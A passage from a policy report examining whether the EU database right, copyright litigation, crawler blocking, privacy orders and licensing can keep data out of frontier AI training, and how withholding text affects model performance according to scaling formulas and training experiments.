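The sports leagues kept publishing their fixture lists after losing the right in 2004. This small comparison is direct evidence that the right was unnecessary for databases that a business produces anyway, but we can learn little from it about a publisher that has to pay to collect every entry.

### What owners said about their investments

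In August and September 2005, the Commission also surveyed 101 stakeholders in the database industry online. Most respondents believed that the right had brought legal certainty, reduced the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities, and publishers argued that it was crucial to their success. Most respondents also thought the right had helped Europe catch up with American investment, although the directory showed the American lead growing.

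For its second evaluation of the database right, the European Commission held a public consultation in 2017, which received 113 replies. Of the database owners who answered, 50.8 percent agreed that the right had encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated the production of databases. Among all respondents, 41.3 percent agreed and 45.2 percent disagreed.

The contractor ran a separate online survey. *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (Fisher, Chicot and colleagues, 2018) reports that the right did not seem to have encouraged makers to invest. Most owners answered that it had not influenced whether they collected or generated data, set up a database or checked its contents. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample does not represent the industry. Its size is also uncertain, since they count 145 database users and makers among the respondents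 and the Commission counts 105.

Both results can be accurate, because the questions were different. Respondents to the consultation answered a question about the effect of the right in general, and an owner who wants to keep the right has a reason to answer yes. The contractor asked owners about their own decisions. Those answers are probably the better guide to investment, though an owner may not know what the company would have done under another law, especially if it started after 1998 and has never worked without the right.

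Some users in the contractor's survey, however, reported that one of the right's main benefits was access to databases that would not have existed, or would not have been available, without it. Users have less reason than owners to exaggerate its benefits, but they had not built these databases and could rarely have known what the builders would have done without the right.

Owners valued the right for other reasons. In the contractor's survey, 42 percent of makers reported high or moderate benefits from legal clarity and 32 percent from protection against outsiders. A company that already has a database can enjoy these benefits without spending more on data. About a third of makers and nearly half of users reported no additional costs, and the right seems to have had little effect overall.

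Fisher and colleagues suggest that the EU database right had a weak effect partly because many database users did not know about it and so might infringe it unknowingly. Database makers could not be sure that the right would deter copying, and many were reluctant to rely on it when investing. If this is correct, a better-known and more predictable right might have encouraged more investment.

### Unproven and disproved

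The Commission concluded in 2018, as it had in 2005, that the right had no proven impact on production, and added "a note of caution" because the evidence was limited. This does not rule out an impact. Mark Davison, a legal scholar whom Onsrud quotes in a later addition to the presentation, went further in 2007, writing that the evidence suggested the right had brought no benefit and that adopting it was a mistake.

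The directory's totals might not show a modest benefit. If the right had led companies to build 10 percent more databases, the increase would have been about 309, based on the 1998 figure. But the total rose by 993 and then fell by 990 within six years, for reasons nobody has established. Swings that large could easily hide an increase of 309, or a similar decrease if the right had discouraged companies from combining existing data.

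A very large and lasting effect is less plausible. To match the United States in 2013, Europe would have needed 9,920 more databases, more than twice as many as the directory listed. The right was meant to help Europe close the gap, but on the only available measure Europe clearly did not close it. How far Europe would have fallen behind without the right is unknown.

The Commission accepted in 2018 that extra protection is economically justified only if it leads to more databases, because it restricts access to existing ones. By that standard, legislators should require supporters of a new right to show a benefit before creating it. Supporters of the database right have not shown one, though the benefit has not been disproved either. Because the right is already in force, this uncertainty has favoured leaving it unchanged.

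### What this implies for a right in training data

Publishers and authors who want a right to license training data rely on the same incentive argument as the database makers. Europe's experience gives little reason to expect that such a right would lead to much more data. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022), which outside contractors prepared, similarly found that companies may need no further incentive to produce data from machines and sensors, though there was little tangible evidence either way. The contractors worried that, as this data became more important for AI, its holders might use the unclear law to keep others from using it.

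The analogy is loose, and some of the differences strengthen the case for a new right. In the 1990s a database company could usually charge subscribers and protect its product with a password. Many websites need to stay open so that search engines and readers can find them, which also exposes them to crawlers. A chatbot that answers readers' questions could cost a news site more of its income than copying cost most database companies, so a new right might prevent a larger loss of investment. The buyers are also a few wealthy developers, who might pay for licences when most customers of a 1990s database would not have.

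However, the database right gave many European database makers protection for contents that no copyright covered. Most authors of articles, books and photographs already have copyright, so a further right would add less to their incentive.

The largest difference is that the EU wanted more databases, whereas anyone who hopes to govern frontier AI through data needs owners or governments to be able to withhold it. Counting databases cannot show whether owners gained that power, because a right that did nothing to encourage database production could still let a newspaper refuse a developer access to its data.

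The Commission's findings on access, which are more relevant, suggest that the database right gave owners little extra control. People deciding whether to use a database worried mostly about its price and contract terms, and much less about the directive's restrictions. The Commission thought that price and contracts would have mattered just as much without the directive. A right in training data might restrict more if it covered data that owners create themselves, which the 2004 rulings excluded from the database right.

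The two purposes can also conflict. If a right in training data worked as an incentive, companies would produce more good data and sell it to the developers who could afford it. A government that wanted to slow those developers would instead have helped them. The legislators of 1996 saw the opposite problem, since they wanted to increase the supply of information and every refusal by an owner worked against that aim.

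A right might also affect whether owners publish their data, which a count of databases could miss. The 2022 study considered extending the database right to machine-generated data and noted that makers might then be more willing to release it, because they could act against misuse afterwards. A website owner who could sue over unauthorised training might likewise be less inclined to put pages behind a login. Readers would benefit, but developers could copy the pages more easily, and the owner would depend entirely on being able to prove the copying.

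A legislature that adopted such a right as an experiment might find the right hard to repeal. In 2005 the Commission listed repeal among its options but expected considerable resistance from the industry. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the Commission should not overlook abolition, given the limited evidence that the right had any benefit. The EU has since narrowed the right without repealing it.

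Fisher and colleagues also suggested a way to make the right easier to judge. Protection would last five years, and an owner could renew it any number of times by registering the database and depositing a copy. If the owner had made the database public, anyone could consult the copy once it was old. Such a register would have given the Commission the count it lacked. With a similar register for training data, developers could also see which collections they need permission to use, though registration would burden individual writers and small websites much more than large publishers.

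## Whether law and access controls keep data out of training runs

Copyright covers far more of a training corpus than the database right does, and owners can claim it without proving any investment. Authors, newspapers and record labels have filed dozens of copyright suits over AI training. Websites have tried to block crawlers, and privacy regulators have halted some uses of personal data. These measures have made data more expensive and sometimes delayed its use, but none is known to have stopped a frontier developer from training a model.

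### Fair use in American courts

American copyright law has no exception written for AI, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The defence is stronger if the copying served a new purpose, which courts call a transformative use, and weaker if the result can replace the original.

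In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, comparing it to a person reading widely to learn to write. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of millions of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online shadow libraries and kept them as a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use.

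Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same California court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, although Meta had also taken their books from shadow libraries. But Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it copies no sentences from the originals. Alsup had rejected this theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. Chhabria accepted it in principle but found that these authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm. The outcome for an author who could document lost sales might therefore depend on which judge heard the case.

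The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a judgment for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The trial judge had found that copying the headnotes to build a competing research tool was not transformative.

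Ross's search engine found existing judgments and did not write new text, and the trial judge had stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Writing for the rightholders' group Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) thinks the decision matters for generative models anyway (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). This is most plausible where a model competes with its own sources, as a chatbot that answers questions about the news may. The ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, though copyright owners have also sued them in New York.

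### What the remedies touched

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or a little over $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 pirated works. Judge Alsup had allowed the authors to sue on behalf of the works' owners. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed about $72 billion.

The company also agreed to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, but it did not have to destroy or retrain a model. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct, so Anthropic received no licence for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, it did not need one for books it bought. The settlement therefore penalised piracy but left a lawful way to train on the same books. At $30 each, 480,000 books would have cost about $14 million, roughly 1% of the settlement.

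Meta paid nothing on the training claim in *Kadrey*. The plaintiffs could still pursue a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

A large developer can evidently treat a lawsuit as an expense, but the cost can stop a small one. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, before any court had ruled against it and five years before the appeal court's decision. Anthropic had raised $13 billion from investors shortly before it settled for $1.5 billion.

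American courts can order infringing copies destroyed, and *The New York Times* asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed when it sued in 2023. Neither the three rulings nor the *Bartz* settlement required a developer to destroy a model. A November 2025 settlement between Warner Music and Suno, which makes a model that generates songs, came closer. Suno said it would retire its existing models after launching new ones trained on licensed music, though it could keep selling the old ones until then.

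### Europe's mining exceptions and the opt-out

The EU has specific exceptions for text and data mining, whereas American courts have a general defence (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The same exceptions also limit the database right, so an owner can opt out of commercial mining but not of mining by research organisations. EU legislators wrote them before chatbots were widely used, and lawyers have since argued over whether they cover training generative models.

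In the best-known German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit research organisation, for copyright infringement. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website while building a dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, although the agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading. Stability used an English-language part of this dataset. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against Kneschke under the German exception for scientific research, and the Higher Regional Court confirmed the result on 10 December 2025. Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, where the case was still pending in spring 2026.

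The Higher Regional Court also held that the agency's opt-out, a ban written in ordinary prose, was not machine-readable when LAION copied the picture in 2021, because software then could not reliably interpret such terms. Language models can now interpret ordinary prose well, so such a ban might count as a valid opt-out today, and developers would find it harder to claim that they had not noticed it.

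The Munich Regional Court has held that the mining exception, which allows copies for analysis, does not cover text a model memorises. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors and won on 11 November 2025. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model and ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing them. The judgment was open to appeal.

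A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on the remaining copyright claim in Getty's suit against Stability. It held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures because the model did not store them. The evidence partly explains the different results, since GEMA could extract the lyrics and Getty's remaining claim did not depend on recovering any picture. The distinction still matters, because an owner can object to a model wherever it is sold if its weights contain copies, but otherwise has to challenge the training in the country where it took place.

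GEMA won again in Munich, this time against Suno. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, the court found that both the training and the outputs infringed copyright, and held Suno rather than its users responsible for the outputs. Suno had blamed complex prompting, but the court found that the prompts were simple, even if GEMA had repeated some more than a hundred times, and that the model's design and memorised data had determined the songs.

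These rulings give developers a strong reason to prevent memorisation. Developers can reduce it by removing duplicates from the training data, and partly hide it by blocking certain outputs, while still training on the lyrics. An order against copies inside a model is harder to satisfy and may require retraining.

### The opinion in Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice came from Hungary. Like Company, which publishes free, ad-funded news websites, sued Google, alleging that Google had trained its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and reproduced them in answers to users. Like Company relied on a right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications.

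On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there was no evidence Google had trained on these articles and that training is not an "online use" of a publication. He added for completeness that, in his view, the general mining exception normally permits training on protected works.

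*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the conditions of the exception. A developer needs lawful access, so it may not collect material from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection. It must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar regards robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit, as a valid way to opt out. He thinks a reservation in a site's terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. His position on piracy is close to Alsup's, although they were applying very different laws.

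Szpunar largely agreed with Google on training but was stricter about a chatbot's answers. In his view, when Gemini retrieves an article in real time, Google can infringe the publisher's right by getting around a barrier such as a paywall, or by following the article's wording so closely that a reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) emphasised the part of the opinion about answers.

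According to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Like Company's own example probably fails the test. The company had published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a special pool, its dimensions, and public criticism of the plan, none of which were in the article.

The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. Cornelißen notes that they often follow such opinions.

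### Training outside the EU

The answer to the training question matters little if EU law does not apply where the training happens. A similar limit in British law had already led Getty to drop its claims over training. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026), an account of the *Like Company* hearing, reports that Google argued Hungarian law cannot apply where the training took place.

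In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar considers whether EU law can protect copyright owners against training carried out outside the EU. He classes the question as hypothetical, like the others about training, and warns that he sometimes offers only a provisional view on hypothetical matters. If the judges follow his advice, they will not answer the training questions, so the case will leave this issue open. He accepts, however, that the EU can regulate chatbot answers without breaching the principle that copyright law applies only within a country's territory.

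The EU's AI Act tries to reach training done abroad by regulating access to the European market. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that companies supplying general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Under the Act's preamble, the requirement applies wherever the training took place. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that this conflicts with copyright law, which applies the rules of the country where the copying occurs. A developer that trains in the United States may infringe no European copyright yet still have to respect European opt-outs to sell its model in Europe. Preiss (2025), in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, reports Quintais's warning that this could leave a gap where nobody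 can enforce the rules.

This condition is useful only if developers want European customers. A preamble also guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duties of its own, so a developer could challenge a fine based on it.

Japan is one place where developers could move training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, use works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the works. Copyright owners cannot opt out, but the use must not unreasonably harm their interests. Copying a database sold for data analysis, for example, could fail that test.

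China has no equivalent exception. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Chinese courts have held platforms liable for images that resembled the television character Ultraman, but a court in Hangzhou favoured treating training more leniently than outputs.

The training text is easy to move abroad because it would fit on a few hard drives. The thousands of chips a training run needs are the main thing keeping it in one place.

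### How websites block crawlers

Owners can also refuse access without going to court. The oldest method is robots.txt, a file that names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it should avoid. A compliant crawler reads the file before it fetches any pages, but the company that runs the crawler can choose to ignore it.

Many websites now use robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. In about a year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover roughly 5 percent of all the text in C4, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

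Bots comply unevenly with robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 130 bots that identified themselves to a university's websites over 40 days, while the researchers changed the file's instructions. Bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, found that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from concern about scraping, which may bias its figures upward, but they could also be too low because they miss crawlers that pose as ordinary visitors.

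Cloudflare tested for disguised crawlers in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them, and asked the AI search company Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare traced some of the visits to an undeclared crawler that imitated the Chrome browser, while OpenAI's crawler stopped at the same restrictions. Perplexity disputed the findings and said Cloudflare had misidentified some of the traffic. The experiment tested retrieval, not training, but crawlers that gather training data can use the same disguise.

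Websites can block crawlers at the network level without the crawlers' cooperation. A company such as Cloudflare sits between the website and its visitors, compares each request with the internet addresses and behaviour patterns of known crawlers, and refuses any it recognises. Some crawlers also sign their requests cryptographically, which lets a site admit them and turn away imitators. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on websites new to its service. A determined scraper can still send its requests through many household internet connections, where they are hard to distinguish from readers' requests.

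The same system can charge for access. Under Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, a site answers a crawler's request with a price and the web code 402, which means "payment required". The crawler can repeat the request with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare then delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site. At a tenth of a cent per page, a developer would pay $2.14 million to fetch as many pages as Common Crawl collected in August 2026. Few sites would earn much, but a developer would have to pay again for each new crawl.

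A publisher that blocks Google's crawler disappears from Google's search results, so Google offers a separate robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, that lets a site refuse training for Gemini and remain in search. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also plan to honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal does not stop chatbots from retrieving pages to answer users. A site can see that a crawler took a page, but not whether the company later trained on it.

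Blocking crawlers also does not remove the text they have already collected, which remains in archives and in developers' own collections. Sites could not name OpenAI's GPTBot in robots.txt until OpenAI announced it in August 2023. A site's restrictions do not cover copies of its material on other sites. A photographer whose picture appears on an agency's website depends on the agency's robots.txt file, and lyrics may appear on hundreds of sites that their author does not control.

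### The public summary of training content

An owner who suspects that a developer ignored an opt-out needs to know what the developer trained on. Szpunar refers owners to the AI Act, which requires each provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content.

The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A provider has to state, among other things:

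- the approximate size of the training data for text, images, sound and video, within broad ranges;
- the names of large public datasets it used, and whether it used licensed collections, its users' data or synthetic data;
- the websites from which it collected the most material, normally the top 10 percent of domain names, with a shorter list for small companies;
- how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

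The broad ranges reveal little about a frontier corpus, because the highest range for text covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. The list of domains is more useful. If a developer scraped ten million domains, it would have to name a million of them. A newspaper could probably find its site on the list, but a blogger whose site was among the other nine million could not tell whether the developer had used it. The summary would not show whether a particular article or photograph was in the data. Hausenloy and colleagues want developers to send government auditors much more detailed dataset reports, which the public would not see.

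The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty, with the same fines that apply to models above the compute threshold. Under the Act's preamble, the office is not supposed to check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. It can penalise a missing or inadequate summary, but a copyright owner whose opt-out was ignored still has to go to court, though the summary may help the owner decide whom to sue.

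### Privacy orders

Privacy regulators have acted faster than courts. They can intervene while a company is still preparing to use personal data, without waiting for an individual to prove a loss. In each case below, regulators stopped a company from using certain data or offering a service.

| Regulator | Company | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | OpenAI | ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks, March to April 2023 |
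| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Meta | Training on Facebook and Instagram posts from the EU | About eleven months, June 2024 to May 2025 |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office | Meta | Training on posts from Britain | About three months, June to September 2024 |
| Brazil's data protection authority | Meta | Training on data from Brazil | About two months, July to August 2024 |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | X | Training the Grok model on EU posts collected from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | Permanent for those posts |

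Italy and Brazil issued formal orders. Meta paused in the EU and Britain after regulators raised concerns, and X gave an undertaking after the Irish regulator took it to court.

Meta's European pause ended on 27 May 2025, after the company had given users more information and a form for objecting. Four days earlier, a court in Cologne had refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 during the pause, so keeping some European posts out of training did not prevent it from building new models. Once the pause ended, Meta could use many of those posts.

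Only the agreement with X kept data out permanently, and it covered less than three months of posts. Regulators have sometimes gone further and required companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photographs. A year later it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both companies' systems were small and specialised, and losing them cost far less than losing a frontier model would.

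European regulators claim a similar power. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, advised that those regulators could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data. They have not used this power against a frontier model. Deletion would punish the developer severely and take the model away from its users, so a regulator would probably first consider a fine or a change in the company's practices.

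### The price of permission

Owners have had more success getting paid for their work than keeping it out of models. According to press reports, Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year. The Reddit deal alone costs more than twice as much per year as the $25 million of computing in the earlier example of a 15-trillion-token training run.

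Such prices are modest for the largest technology companies but, like licence fees in general, burden universities and start-ups most. Legal costs had a similar effect, since Anthropic could pay its settlement while Ross closed. Charging for data could therefore strengthen the leading developers by leaving them with fewer competitors.

An opt-out does not guarantee that the owner will be paid, either. A publisher that depends on Google for readers, for example, cannot easily threaten to withdraw. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google. Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and says that no competition authority has found publishers to have this bargaining power.

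The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a hasty judgment in the same case could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, without ensuring that creators consent or receive a fair share of the money. Individual authors often cannot negotiate licences as large rightholders can, and a publisher or platform may sell access to work whose authors would have refused.

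Most data owners who can refuse seem willing to sell, or to accept compensation afterwards. Even if many owners refused together, they would constrain a frontier developer only if they could detect copying abroad and the developer could not train a good model on the remaining data.

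## What happens to models when text is withheld

The quality of the model a developer can train on the remaining text depends on how much text was withheld and what it contained. Researchers have formulas for the effect of quantity, but to find the effect of content they have to train models that differ only in their training text and compare the results.

### Data, model size and loss

Researchers track progress in pretraining by a model's loss, the average error of its predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and its overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text. A model that always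 gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call the Chinchilla formula after a model the team trained to test its findings:

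loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language can't be predicted perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the training data grows, both with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the number of tokens cuts the third by 18 percent.

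The formula was fitted to earlier models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study, notes that those models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek's largest corpus is 66 times that 500 billion maximum, so applying the formula to current models means extrapolating far beyond the original data.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and then loses part of the text:

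| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10^11 | 10^13 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 1.858 |
| Half the text | 10^11 | 5 × 10^12 | 0.074 | 0.114 | 1.878 |
| Half the text, model twice as large | 2 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^12 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 1.863 |
| A tenth of the text, model ten times as large | 10^12 | 10^12 | 0.034 | 0.179 | 1.903 |

Halving the training text raises the loss by about 0.020, which lowers the typical probability the model gives the right token from 15.6 percent to 15.3 percent. But training on half the text also takes half the computation, so the developer can double the size of the model and use the same total compute as before. The loss is then only about 0.005 higher than in the original run.

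By the same formula, withholding half of a developer's corpus would raise the loss by 0.005, about as much as taking away one in six of its training chips and leaving its text intact. Withholding nine-tenths would do as much harm as taking away roughly four chips in five. The developer could not then restore the original loss with a model of any size, because the data term alone would exceed the sum of the two terms in the original plan.

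### What the formula leaves out

The formula's constants are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that a developer should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but at the scale of this example the formula puts the best ratio above 100. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that, with both exponents near 0.35, the data constant would have to be about 2.85 times the size constant for the two to agree. In the 2022 formula the constants are almost equal. If the rule of 20 is right, the original plan already used more text than it needed, so halving the text and doubling the model would bring the run closer to the best ratio and lower the loss slightly.

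Larger models also cost more to run. A model with twice as many parameters performs about twice as many operations for every token it writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users therefore train a smaller model on far more text than the example recommends. Meta did this with its Llama models, according to *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024). A shortage of text would push such a developer towards larger models, so the harm could appear in its electricity bill and prices more than in its test scores.

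The formula also treats all tokens alike. It predicts the same drop in loss from a trillion tokens of medical journals as from a trillion tokens of hotel reviews, and it counts reading one page ten times the same as reading ten pages. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it might change very little even if a model lost most of its knowledge of a narrow field.

### Training only on openly licensed text

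In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case, in which every owner who has not given permission refuses. They used only text in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use it for any purpose. They gathered 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, open-source code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out text written by models because its legal status is unclear.

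The first experiment compared several datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The openly licensed mixture beat earlier openly licensed collections on every test. FineWeb, a carefully filtered dataset of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The mixture scored highest on school science questions and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but did clearly worse than FineWeb on tests of everyday common sense. One of these, HellaSwag, depends heavily on subjects found in personal blogs, hobby sites and tutorials, few of which carry an open licence.

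They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens of licensed text and one on 2 trillion, and compared them with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The first model beat the comparison models on more than half the tests and was much better at writing code. The second was competitive with Meta's Llama 2. Both results make the licensed text look somewhat better than it is, because the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024 and developers have since become better at selecting data.

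The result also shows how quickly open text runs out. Kandpal and colleagues built their mixture for 1 trillion tokens and already had to repeat some sources six times. They trained the 2-trillion-token model on the same mixture about twice over, so it read some sources up to 16 times. At about 4 bytes per token, 7.6 terabytes is roughly 1.9 trillion tokens before cleaning, or 6 percent of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used. By the 2022 formula, cutting DeepSeek's corpus to that size would raise the loss by about 0.08, four times the rise from halving the text in the example. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both openly licensed models on most tests. It was trained with more computation as well as more text, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

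### Respecting crawler opt-outs

In a less extreme case, a developer trains on the open web but obeys websites' robots.txt opt-outs. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of complying. They took FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected before the sites had objected, which reduced the number of tokens by 8 percent. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full dataset and one from the reduced dataset.

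Across ten general tests, the model trained without the opted-out text averaged 42.8 percent and the other model averaged 42.5 percent. The lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, where the models scored 57.5 and 52.2 percent. On the other nine tests, the model trained without the opted-out text averaged 41.1 percent, against 41.4 for the other. Neither difference in averages is large enough to mean much.

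Both models scored so close to chance that the tests could hardly have revealed a serious loss of knowledge from missing an expert source. They scored about 20 percent on a common-sense test with five options and 26 to 27 percent on another with four, where guessing would earn 20 and 25 percent. Both models were also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measured the effect of changing the mix of text, not of reducing its quantity.

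Fan and colleagues next removed every page from a list of 1,158 news publishers, another 4 percent or so of the tokens. The average barely changed, at 42.6, and the models did no worse on questions about current events and politics, probably because other sites repeat the news. Before any removal, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page. The newspaper's opt-out lowered that share by only about a quarter, to 0.267 percent, largely because other sites had republished the text.

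The obedient model was weaker at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead. The clearest loss was in medicine, where a few large publishers that supply much of the best text had opted out. The researchers took an obedient model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and gave it 100 billion more, either with or without medical pages from sites that had refused. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on checking claims about health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. In a similar experiment with a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, the medical pages made almost no difference. Specialist text may therefore help only once a model has learned enough from ordinary text to use it.

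### Pirated books and the models that read them

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without certain books, but they can compare its knowledge of books that were and were not in its likely training data. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) made this comparison using 12,916 books and leading models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. Some of the books were in Books3, a collection of the full text of pirated books that developers could have used for training. The study tested the models on each book with a name cloze test, in which a model has to fill in a character's name that has been removed from a passage.

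Simply comparing models' scores on books inside and outside Books3, a dataset of pirated books, would mislead, because pirates may prefer popular books, and a model can learn about those from reviews and fan sites. The researchers therefore used the fact that Books3 covers some publication years better than others. If a book's publication year affects a model's score only by changing the book's chance of being in Books3, the researchers can estimate the effect of inclusion from differences between years. Economists call a variable used this way an instrumental variable. The method fails if models score higher on books from some years for another reason.

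Models did significantly better on books in the collection, especially less popular ones. This fits the medical result, since text matters most when its contents aren't repeated elsewhere. But *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of the paper, attributes its reported gain of 21 to 23 percent for some models to the method and to a very narrow definition of performance. The second objection is hard to dispute, because naming a character in an obscure novel shows that a model has seen that novel but is little evidence of its general ability.

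The comparison could also understate the effect, because developers had other ways to get the books. Anthropic's library of pirated books, for example, may have included many that were missing from Books3.

### How much better data is worth

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures what developers gained from better text, rather than what they lose when text is withheld. Patel and Han collected one public training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on many combinations of them. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest corpora contain pages that trained classifiers selected as the most useful from scrapes of the whole web.

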